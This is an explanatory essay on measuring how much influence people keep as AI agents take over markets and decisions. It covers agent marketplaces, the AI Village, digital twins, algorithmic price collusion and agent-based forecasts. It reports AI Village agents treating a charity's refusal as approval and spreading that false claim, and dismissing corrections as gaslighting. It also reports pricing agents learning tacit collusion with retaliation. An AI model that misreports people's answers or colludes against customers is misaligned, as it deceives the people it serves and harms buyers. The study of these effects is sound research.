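People influence a decision to the extent that it would have been different if they had wanted something else. Suppose a simulated town decides whether to build a road. A researcher runs the simulation 100 times with residents who want the road and 100 times with residents who oppose it, and changes nothing else. If the town builds the road in 90 of the first runs and 20 of the second, the residents' wishes changed the chance of building it by 70 percentage points. If it builds the road in 85 of the first runs and 80 of the second, their wishes hardly mattered, even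 though residents who wanted the road usually got it.

A researcher could repeat this comparison as AI agents take over more of the town's jobs, to see whether the gap shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people would be unable to regain their influence, so a full test would have the residents try to reverse a decision. But the result depends on how the simulated residents respond when a decision goes against them, since residents written to accept everything will have little influence in any run.

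### A market with nobody in it

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market at Microsoft with AI agents as both buyers and sellers. In the larger version, 100 agents shop on behalf of customers and 300 represent businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Software generated the customers, menus and prices. Each restaurant customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, exchanges messages with their agents, receives offers and pays for one.

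Nobody eats anything, so the researchers calculate how much each customer benefits:

```
benefit = value of the order − price
```

An order that includes everything the customer asked for is worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other order is worth nothing. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a customer who pays $18 for a complete order gains $40 − $18 = $22. A customer who asked for outdoor seating and pays $18 at a restaurant without it loses $18. The market's consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all customers.

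When the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. When agents had to search for themselves, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 led to worse choices, lowering welfare by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

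The agents also took the first offer they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases and almost never took the third, so a restaurant in such a market would gain more by replying quickly than by cooking better food. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10 to 30 times advantage for the business that answers first. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor, the advantage was 4.5 times (60 percent against 13.3 percent).

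These findings about how AI agents shop don't depend on having real people in the market, although the models are now old. But the simulation can't show how long such losses would last, because neither the customers nor their agents learned anything from a bad order. A real person whose agent kept booking restaurants without outdoor seating might tell it to wait for three offers, switch to another agent or phone the restaurant herself. Some of the weaker models also paid more to businesses that advertised invented awards, and a real customer who found out could warn others or demand her money back. Bansal and colleagues say the same software could include human shoppers, but they leave that to future work.

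### A market with 69 people behind it

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents traded people's real belongings. The company recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees in December 2025 and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each one for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then haggled on Slack without consulting the employees again.

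Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In Runs B and C, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Only the deals in Run A counted, but Anthropic didn't reveal this until participants had completed a survey about the results of all four runs.

In Run A, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and their owners then met to exchange the goods. The researchers compared prices for the same items across runs and found that Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each gap was roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. In one extreme case, an Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 in one run and a Haiku agent sold it for $35 in another. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because they cover only completed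 deals and Opus may have been better at finding good ones.

The participants didn't seem to mind. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got in the Opus run and 11 preferred what they got in the Haiku run. A split that uneven could easily come from chance, but the sample is also too small to rule out a real preference. Even if 70 percent of all such people preferred the Opus results, a sample of 28 would have only about an even chance of producing a statistically significant result.

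Researchers could have found the price gap with simulated owners, but they needed real ones to learn whether the people who got worse deals noticed. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a bad deal lowers welfare by definition, so the welfare formula can't show whether a customer who is worse off is still content. Whether people notice matters for gradual disempowerment because those who don't notice a loss have no reason to resist it.

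The experiment also gives some evidence of how much people influenced their agents' deals. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher, and once Anthropic accounted for that, the instruction made no detectable difference. Buyers who gave this instruction didn't pay less either. So the prices people named affected the outcome, but their instructions about style had little effect. The model, which Anthropic chose for them without telling them, mattered more. The evidence about instructions is only suggestive, because people chose their own, and those who chose aggressive ones may differ in other ways.

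The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, trading with colleagues and spending money they had just been given. People who distrust AI, or for whom losing $30 on a ruby would matter, would probably watch their agents more closely. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey. The employees rated losses that might have been real, but the real run used Opus for everyone, so nobody had to honour a deal that Haiku had made.

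They also couldn't veto a purchase. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

### Contact that nobody controls

The AI Village gives agents much freer contact with the public. Its agents have their own computers, email accounts and internet access, and they pursue goals such as raising money for charity. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the project has run every weekday since April 2025. AI Digest, which runs the project, describes on its *Village blog* a park event that four agents organised and 23 people attended.

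Until August 2025, anyone watching could message the agents. Viewers helped them when they got stuck, sent them on pointless errands and sometimes trolled them. The organisers then closed the chat to see what the agents could do alone. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) compares fundraisers held before and after the chat closed. The agents raised about $2,000 in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, although the later models were much more capable.

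Tekofsky's main explanation is that fewer people were following along, and viewers had been the main donors. That is plausible, but AI agents were also no longer a novelty, and the 2026 agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Tekofsky compares the project to anthropology and says that it can't isolate causes. It can still reveal causes that a simulation's designer might leave out. For example, simulated donors don't get bored of AI fundraisers unless the designer programs them to.

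Some of the people the agents contacted had never agreed to take part. The programmer Rob Pike was furious to receive an AI-written email thanking him for his contributions to computing. The organisers now approve or reject every message to a stranger, because the agents kept overestimating how much people would value hearing from them. The approval step is considerate, but it means the project records fewer such reactions.

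AI agents sometimes misread replies from real people. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how agents offered charities a website that checks who qualifies for benefits. Heifer International politely declined, probably with an automatic reply. The agents recorded this as approval, and by the end of the campaign they were telling others that the charity was using their tool to check more than 100 million people. The agents also spent a day searching for a document they had made up, and when people told them it didn't exist, they took the correction as gaslighting.

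In both cases, a person said no and the agents carried on, which is a loss of influence on a very small scale. But the organisers could still have stopped the agents or rewritten their instructions at any time. Kozobarich also picked these episodes from more than a year of activity, so they don't show how often agents disregard people.

Edge Esmeralda, a temporary village in California, tried a more organised version in June 2026. Several hundred people, many from the technology industry, spend up to a month there together. According to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, 239 residents each had an agent that had access to the village calendar, learned its owner's interests and negotiated introductions with other agents.

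The agents considered 9,688 possible matches and proposed 572 introductions. In 147 cases, about a quarter, the people involved accepted and began chatting. For an accepted match, the agents typically negotiated for 4.9 seconds, and it typically took 20 hours from the discovery of the match until both people had agreed. A simulation in which people answer as fast as agents would leave out this delay, which gives people time to think but also gives busy owners a reason to have their agents stop asking them.

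Residents set up 82 AI personas with stated values, and these personas decided how to divide a real fund of $10,000 among 35 proposals, including a sauna and a bucket hat. The residents were not asked to confirm the final allocation. One said their persona had voted much as they would have, while another corrected a vote. A persona's agreement with its owner doesn't show that the owner's stated values influenced the allocation. To measure that influence, the organisers would have to change a persona's stated values and see whether the money went somewhere else.

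Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda (2026) published its predictions, including that residents with active agents would make more new acquaintances than residents with idle agents. Cosmos Institute's account doesn't report that comparison, and the result would be hard to interpret anyway, since sociable people may use their agents more. Residents had also come partly to meet each other, so some of the 147 pairs would have talked without any help. For the next village, the organisers want to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents with human approval, and a mixture of the two, which would give much better evidence about what the agents change.

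### Imitating one person

Researchers could also have language models play the missing people. The most demanding version is a digital twin, a language model that receives detailed information about one real person and answers questions on that person's behalf.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave AI "twins" of real people those people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the people's answers and the twins' answers, which shows whether people who scored higher than others had twins who did too.

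| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75 percent is only 12 points better than the 63 percent that random answers reach. The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond the 14 basic facts. They raised the correlation, but only to 0.2, which is still weak.

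An earlier study based on two-hour interviews reported much better results. Peng and colleagues point out that it calculated correlations differently, across all the questions that each person answered. A model can score well on that measure by predicting what nearly everyone thinks. For example, a prediction that someone likes holidays more than parking fines will usually be right, but it doesn't capture how that person differs from her neighbours. The earlier study's data are not public, so other researchers can't easily check what explains the rest of the difference.

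In these studies, errors about individuals often didn't cancel out in the average, so they can matter even to someone who simulates a whole economy. The twins' average answer differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the 164 outcomes. The typical gap was about a third of a standard deviation, and the researchers calculate that a survey of about ten people would estimate the average equally well.

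*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) shows that how well digital twins predict people's average response is a poor guide to how well they predict individual responses, and vice versa. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people, the twins reproduced the average human effect almost exactly but barely predicted who would respond to the wording. In a different experiment, the twins made their best predictions of individuals, but their average effect was in the wrong direction.

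### Imitating a crowd

Results for groups vary with the task and the model. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to repeat a human experiment in which 625 players on a grid each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. They tried nine models and picked Llama 4, which came closest to the human results. Like people, its agents cooperated less after the first rounds, and then their cooperation levelled off.

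The individual agents behind that curve behaved differently from people. They cooperated in 29 percent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 37 percent and 17 points for people. They also responded differently to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made the group's ups and downs more lifelike but didn't fix this. The researchers could pick the best of nine models only because they already had the human data. Someone simulating an economy that doesn't exist yet would lack the data to make that choice.

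Markets are harder for AI agents to imitate. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment in which the economist Vernon Smith had people trade in a double auction. Theory predicted a price of $2. By the fifth round, the human traders' prices typically differed from it by 3.5 percent, compared with 11.7 percent for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6 percent for the larger GPT-5.4 and 28.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers by a cent at a time and often failed to reach a deal.

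Models don't always differ from people in the same direction, so researchers can't apply one correction to every simulation. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of earlier studies, reports that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to theory than people in bargaining, cooperation and coordination games. But the agents on the grid cooperated less than people, and the traders in the auction ended up further from theory, so correcting for the general pattern would have made both simulations worse.

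A simulation can even lead to the wrong conclusion about a policy. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market like car repair, where the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't. Four GPT-5.1 sellers competed for four GPT-5.1 customers over 16 rounds. In some markets, a rule let customers verify which repair they had received, so sellers couldn't charge for a bigger job than they had done.

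In a human experiment with nearly the same setup, this rule raised the market's efficiency from 13 to 34 percent of the possible gains. With GPT-5.1 agents that had no special instructions about their motives, efficiency fell from 47 to 9 percent. The agents also sent most of their business to one seller, while people spread theirs across sellers. A government that tested the rule on these agents would have rejected a rule that helps people. But if AI agents eventually do most of the buying and selling, the simulated result may be the relevant one, and the rule could start to hurt the customers it once protected.

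Few researchers would catch such an error, since only about a third of the studies in the PIMMUR audit backed their claims about people with data about people. Even a simulation that perfectly reproduced how people treat each other might not show how they treat AI. The review cites an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes in which each player picks a number and wins by coming closest to a fixed fraction of the average. People picked significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people, as a player should when expecting more calculating opponents.

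### Refusing, organising, voting, suing and leaving

People who are losing influence can respond in several ways, and how far gradual disempowerment goes depends on whether those responses still work. Simulated people rarely respond in these ways, sometimes because the software doesn't allow it and sometimes because the model is unlikely to generate such behavior.

The easiest difference to measure is how often people leave. In Erlei and Meub's market, a customer could walk away in any round and collect 1.6 points. When customers could verify repairs but couldn't recognise sellers from earlier rounds, the AI customers bought in 98.5 percent of cases, even though they averaged only 1.3 points and would have done better by staying away. In the human version of that market, people averaged 2.2 points and walked away 12 percent of the time. When people couldn't verify repairs, they averaged 1.2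 points or less but still bought in at least 73 percent of cases, so a simulation in which people promptly abandon every system that serves them badly would also be wrong.

People could not refuse an agent's decision in either experimental market. The customers in *Magentic Marketplace* exist only as a list of wants, and the employees in Project Deal had agreed in advance to honour whatever their agents decided. In the Californian village, where people could say no, most proposed introductions failed.

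Organising requires people to find out that others share their complaint. The agents in the Pokhara town could hardly do this, because nearly all their invitations to talk failed. In California, agents made it easier. One resident told an agent that a trip to the coast would be nice, the agent mentioned the idea to other agents, and someone who heard about it this way set up a group. This example is only a trip to the coast, but the same process could help workers or tenants find each other. A simulation that gives AI agents only to firms and governments would leave out this effect and probably exaggerate how much influence people lose.

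Simulated citizens vote, and Rehm's agents passed laws about fishing, but a simulation can't easily include how voting affects the voter. Cosmos Institute worries that someone whose agent votes for her will read fewer proposals, hear fewer opposing arguments and take less responsibility for the result. If so, her views may become vaguer each year, which can't happen to a persona with a fixed list of values, and her agent will have less to represent.

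To sue, a person must feel wronged enough to pay a lawyer and wait for years. The agents in *Law in Silico* can bring cases, but waiting is no burden to them, so the number of cases they bring is weak evidence of how many real people would sue.

Researchers could add some of these responses without simulating people. A second Project Deal could show participants what their agents had agreed to, let them cancel deals, and let them switch to another model for the next round. Giving 69 people $100 each would cost $6,900. The experiment would show whether people who get worse deals eventually notice and leave, which is the main question the first one left open. It wouldn't show whether they would organise or sue, because losing a few dollars in a week-long office market is too small a loss to prompt either.

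## Has a result from simulated agents been confirmed in a real market?

The best-documented comparison between simulated sellers and a real market uses price records from thousands of petrol stations. In simulations, pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. In Germany, profit margins rose at competing petrol stations once all of them had apparently adopted pricing software. This rise is consistent with the simulations, but the German data can't show that the same process caused it.

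### Two sellers and a table of numbers

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two sellers with similar products that each cost 1 to supply. In every period, each seller chose one of 15 prices at the same time as the other, then saw what the other had charged. If they had set prices only once, each choosing its best price given the other's, both would have charged about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist selling both products would have charged about 1.92.

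The sellers used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error, rather than language models, and started with no knowledge of the market. Each seller had a table with 225 rows, one for each pair of prices the two sellers could have charged in the previous period, and 15 columns, one for each price it could charge now. Each of the 3,375 entries was an estimate of the seller's present and future profit from charging that price in that situation.

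In each period, the program goes through four steps:

1. It finds the row for the last period's prices.
2. It picks the price with the highest entry in that row, or sometimes a random price in order to gather information.
3. It observes its profit and the other seller's price, which together with its own price determines the next row.
4. It updates the one entry it has just used.

The update follows this rule:

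```
new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in next row)
```

Here α is the weight on new information, and δ is the value of next period's profit compared with this period's. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. If the old entry is 5.00, the seller earns 0.30, and the best entry in the next row is 6.00, then the new entry is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 5.15.

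The last term lets a program learn that a price cut has consequences. If the other seller responds to cuts with low prices, the rows that follow a cut will have low entries, and these gradually lower the entry for the cut itself.

At first, the programs chose every price at random. In the main experiment, about two-thirds of their choices were still random after 100,000 periods, and about 2 percent were after a million. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and treated learning as complete once neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

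### What happened after a price cut

They measured the profit gain, which is 0 percent if the sellers earn only the competitive profit and 100 percent if they earn as much as a monopolist would. The average gain was between 70 and 90 percent across a wide range of learning settings. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) found the same range after translating the original program into another programming language.

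Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for sellers who keep prices high because a cut would bring retaliation. High prices alone don't prove this, because a badly trained program might charge them only because it hasn't learned that it would earn more by charging less. To test for retaliation, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had finished learning, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and watched how the other responded.

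When both programs had been charging 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. More than 95 percent of forced cuts reduced the discounted profits of the program that made them, typically by 3 to 4 percent. After a small cut, both prices fell even further before recovering. A price war would produce this pattern, but a simple return to the earlier prices would not.

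The researchers also removed the conditions that make retaliation effective. With programs that had no memory of past prices, the profit gain almost disappeared. With programs that gave much less weight to future profits (a δ of 0.35), it fell to 16 percent, most of which could come from having only 15 prices to choose from. This is strong evidence that retaliation kept prices high in the simulation.

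### Would it take a century?

At one typical setting, learning took an average of 850,000 periods. Frick (2026) notes in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that German petrol prices changed about once an hour. If each period lasted an hour, learning would take 97 years.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms can train their programs before using them. The second reply is only partly convincing, because when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. Most of what a program had learned therefore applied only to its old opponent, although it adapted to the new one in less than a tenth of the time its original training took.

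Faster learning methods help more. Frick used one that updates its estimates for many similar prices at once, and it could settle on high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices change hourly. That is still longer than the couple of years that margins took to rise in Germany, and retaliation made price cuts unprofitable in only 36 percent of cases.

Another objection is that the two programs were identical. Calvano and colleagues accept that programs of the same kind may coordinate more easily. They also kept demand constant in the main experiment, but this seems to matter less, since random changes in demand lowered the profit gain only to between 70 and 80 percent. A competitor that entered and left at random lowered it further, to below 60 percent, and made many price cuts profitable. Calvano and colleagues did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs, which could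 make it hard for its rival to tell whether a price cut broke their coordination or reflected cheaper supplies.

The result could also depend on the learning rule. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) find no consensus among theorists, because different algorithms, or combinations of them, can make a market more or less competitive. The simulation is therefore good evidence that simple programs can learn to collude, but weak evidence of how often commercial software does.

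Managers at real firms may also intervene when software sets prices. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), people in an experiment could let an algorithm set their prices, and between 45 and 86 percent did. But they often overrode it or undercut other people's algorithms, and there was little sign of collusion. The experiment may understate the risk of collusion, because firms that expected collusion to be profitable would have more reason to adopt the software and leave it running.

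### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The stations' prices are public, but a list of which ones bought the software is not. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They used four signs:

- how many times a day it changed its price
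- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

A station counted as an adopter if its largest breaks in at least two of these fell within four weeks of each other. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, report that about 20 percent of stations met this test. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was arriving, which suggests that the method worked reasonably well, though it will have misclassified some stations.

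Stations that buy pricing software may differ from the rest. For example, a well-run station might be more likely to buy the software and also earn higher margins for other reasons. To deal with this, Assad and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which makes adoption more likely but has no other effect on the outcome. They chose the share of stations in the same brand that had adopted the software, because the brand's headquarters may help pay for it. This works only if headquarters didn't do anything else at the same time that raised margins, such as launching a loyalty card.

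| Local market | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| One station | No increase |
| Two or three stations, of which only some adopted | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopted | Increase |

Clark and Ershov estimate that margins rose almost 40 percent in markets where every station adopted, compared with markets where none did. They estimate that adoption in general raised margins by roughly 15 percent. These percentages apply to the margin, not the pump price, so a station that earned 10 cents a litre before would earn 4 cents more after a 40 percent increase.

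The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A notice from MSI (2024) for a talk by Ershov puts it at 30 percent instead of almost 40. Many accounts, including one by Hammond and colleagues, repeat figures of 9 and 28 percent from a 2020 draft.

Margins didn't rise at stations without local competitors, which makes the study much more convincing. If the software had only predicted demand better, those stations should have benefited too, so it probably affected competition. Clark and Ershov also report that where all stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but their response to price increases didn't change. This pattern resembles the retaliation in the simulation.

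### What the petrol data can't show

Assad and colleagues could observe prices but not the software that set them. They don't know whether it learned by trial and error, as Q-learning does, or whether competing stations used the same product. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If two neighbouring stations used the same product, and its designers had programmed it to match price cuts, margins could rise with the same quick responses to cuts, even if no program had learned to collude.

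The slow rise in margins could mean that the programs were learning, but managers could also have adjusted the settings over time. Hammond and colleagues write that the results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude, while *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, rated the draft's evidence "weak positive". The lower rating seems right for the claim that the algorithms learned to collude, but the evidence that the software weakened competition is considerably stronger.

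The simulation also didn't forecast the German result, since most of the adopting stations switched in 2017, three years before Calvano and colleagues published their article. A forecast would have been stronger evidence, but the comparison is still informative because nobody tuned the simulation to match German petrol prices.

Evidence from other markets is thinner. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) predicted that algorithms could benefit shoppers where comparing products takes a lot of effort, and found a pattern in online prices consistent with this. But it inferred which sellers use algorithms from how closely their prices followed competitors', and shared costs could also make prices move together. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that researchers still dispute how large the threat from self-learning algorithms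 is outside the petrol market.

### Sellers that have read about price wars

Language models remove one objection to the Q-learning result, that agents need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude, because they already know a great deal about prices. Anthropic's AI sellers agreed on minimum prices in three rounds. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that agents based on GPT-4 charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude, and that the wording of their prompts affected how much more they charged.

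Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that prompt wording had a similar effect on DeepSeek-V3.1, although prices were further from the monopoly level. Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Making the agents expect to pay damages for overcharging brought prices close to that level, and the difference between the prompts was no longer significant. Having a new competitor enter at random worked best, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for such a market.

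In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a prompt telling agents to avoid collusion worked much better than Garra's warning, and prices fell almost to cost. Different models and wordings may explain the difference, since a prompt's layout alone can change how such agents behave. In the same study, agents colluded less when they differed from one another. This supports the old objection about identical programs, but is less reassuring if most firms rent their agents from the same few AI companies.

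Agents can also collude without raising prices directly. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 simulation in which firms run by language models divided several products among themselves without communicating. It also describes work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

All these results come from simulations. The German stations adopted their software years before firms could have used language models in this way, so the petrol study provides no direct evidence about language models.

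### What courts have done

In most countries, competition law targets agreements between firms. Clark and Ershov point out that a firm would not usually break the law by independently adopting software that then learned to keep prices high. The best-known lawsuits therefore concern competitors that share a software supplier.

A US appeals court ruled on one of these cases in July 2026. Hotel guests in Atlantic City had sued several casino hotels and the software company Cendyn, alleging that the hotels fed private data on prices and occupancy into a program called Rainmaker and followed its recommendations about 90 percent of the time. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026), the court found the claim plausible and wrote that software can help competitors coordinate without direct contact. It has not ruled that the hotels broke the law.

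The US government is pursuing a similar case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the government reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and that a court let a group of states continue their own case. New York City is considering a law that would let people sue over unfair practices, including some that involve pricing technology. Law360's *NYC Power Act May Spur Algorithmic Pricing And Other Suits* describes the law's chances of passing as uncertain.

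These cases rest on the old principle that competitors may not coordinate through a middleman, so a court could decide them without relying on the simulations or settling whether independent programs can learn to collude. The simulations have had more influence on proposals for future enforcement. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of the firm's market. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could run such tests before firms use the software and flag programs that punish price cuts. This would be a better use of simulation than forecasting prices, because the regulator would be testing the actual program that customers will face.

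A German law passed in 2026 to tackle high fuel prices now allows petrol stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon (Rengier and Preetz, 2026, *Tackling High Fuel Prices*). DICE, an economics institute in Düsseldorf, and the research institute ZEW Mannheim compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change and found that margins had risen, especially on petrol. Two weeks is too short to draw firm conclusions. But the rule limits how software can respond to competitors, so the earlier findings may no longer apply even to the German petrol market.

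### Why petrol stations could be checked

The simulation's result concerned only prices among a few competing sellers, so researchers could check it without knowing anything about wages, elections or how people's values change. They could also measure the outcome, because stations' prices are public and wholesale prices show roughly what the fuel cost. Gradual disempowerment is a claim about economies, states and cultures together, and there is no agreed way to measure how much influence people have over them.

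Stations also adopted the software at different times, and most apparently didn't adopt it during the study, so researchers could compare adopters with non-adopters in the same month, when both faced the same oil price. AI is also spreading unevenly among firms and countries, which makes a similar comparison partly possible for gradual disempowerment. But AI also affects those who hold back from adopting it. A firm that keeps its human workers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and will then look no better off than the adopter, even if AI caused both firms' losses.

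Finally, Germany has many local petrol markets, and a price war in one has little effect on another at the far end of the country. Some markets had one station and others had several, so researchers could separate the software's effect on competition from its other benefits. By contrast, there are fewer than 200 national governments, and they trade, compete and copy one another's laws. None of them is comparable to a petrol station with no competitors nearby, which could adopt the software without affecting competition.

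## Can a simulated society forecast a trend?

The pricing simulations could not have been used to forecast German margins because they contained no German petrol stations, costs or drivers. A forecaster in 2017 would have had to start from the prices that stations were actually charging and calibrate the simulation, which means setting its numbers from real data, such as how many drivers a station loses when it charges a cent more. The forecast would also have needed an error range, and a record of earlier forecasts to show that the range was reliable.

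Researchers can build such a record in two ways. *Economic World Model* (2026) describes a fixed-origin test, in which the simulation starts from the real economy at one date and runs without later data, so researchers can see how its errors grow. In a rolling-origin test, they restart the simulation from real data at a series of dates and forecast a set distance ahead each time. Either way, they need to compare its forecasts with those of a simple rule, such as "next year will be like this year." If the rule does just as well, the simulation has added nothing to the forecast, though it may still help to explain it.

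### One agent for every Austrian

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, built what they believe was the first agent-based model that could compete with standard economic forecasting methods. It has one agent for each of Austria's almost nine million people and more than half a million businesses, which span 62 industries. The agents follow simple rules and use no language model. Tax rates, wages and the amounts each industry buys from the others come from official statistics. Agents form expectations by extrapolating from past output and inflation.

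The researchers matched the simulation to the real economy in the first quarter of 2010, ran it 500 times, simulating three years each time, and averaged the results. They repeated this for every quarter through the third quarter of 2019, which gave them 39 starting points. The table shows the typical error, in percent, in the forecasts of Austria's gross domestic product (GDP).

| Forecasting method | After 1 quarter | After 1 year | After 3 years |
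|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based model | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Rule that uses only GDP's own recent growth | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Theory-based model of the kind central banks use | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Statistical model of eight economic series | 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| The same, with long-run links between the series | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The agent-based model, with its millions of agents, forecast about as accurately as a plain statistical model that can be written on one line. Its errors were smaller over longer periods, but that difference could be due to chance. The result is still an achievement, because critics had long complained that agent-based models have so many adjustable numbers that a researcher can make them match anything. A researcher can't do that when the model is tested on data that wasn't used to fit it.

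The test was also easier than real forecasting. Poledna and colleagues used revised statistics, some of which Austria publishes four or five years late, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The 2010s were fairly calm, too. The period contains only three stretches of three years that don't overlap, so the 39 starting points don't provide 39 separate tests of a three-year forecast.

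Later models have extended the method without clearly beating simple statistical methods. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) covers 38 countries and reports smaller errors than the Austrian model, but in its Austrian example every version failed to predict investment. *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model* (Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti, 2025) found that its model of Italy forecast about as well as simple statistical methods.

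*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) lists two central bank models among the successors: the Bank of Canada's CANVAS and the Bank of Italy's *BeforeIT.jl* (2025). The Italian software automatically compares its forecasts for several countries with those of a simple statistical rule and tests whether the difference is more than chance. Economists in Canada used the Austrian approach to explain inflation after the pandemic, which is useful but is not a forecast. According to *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), they attributed the inflation first to the cost of supplies, then to expectations of further inflation, and finally to demand from reopening firms.

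The euro area model in *Forecasting economic crises* (Hommes and Poledna, 2026) beat its benchmarks and predicted the start of the Great Recession without being given an outside shock. But Hommes and Poledna built it long after 2008, when economists already knew what earlier models had lacked, so the result is much weaker evidence than a warning published in 2007 would have been.

### The British lockdown of 2020

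On 21 May 2020, before the official figure existed, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues published a forecast that British GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5 percent below its level at the end of 2019 (*In and out of lockdown*, 2021). The first official estimate was a fall of 22.1 percent. The median forecast from banks and other institutions that month was 16.6 percent, and the Bank of England's was 30 percent.

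Their model is simpler than the Austrian one, with a single firm for each of 55 industries and a single household. Each day, firms hire or dismiss workers, order supplies and produce what they can. The researchers' main improvement was in how the model handles shortages. In official tables, steelmakers buy from restaurants, presumably for canteens and business lunches. A model that treats every purchase as essential would shut down the steelworks when the restaurants close. The researchers therefore had industry analysts judge which supplies each industry could do without for two months.

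In a later review, the researchers asked how much of their success was luck. Their forecast of the total fall in GDP was almost exactly right, but their original forecasts for individual industries were wrong by about 14 percentage points on average. Even the revised model did badly on air travel and car making. They also found that different combinations of assumptions could produce a realistic total. For example, a severe lockdown in a flexible economy can reduce GDP by as much as a milder one in a rigid economy.

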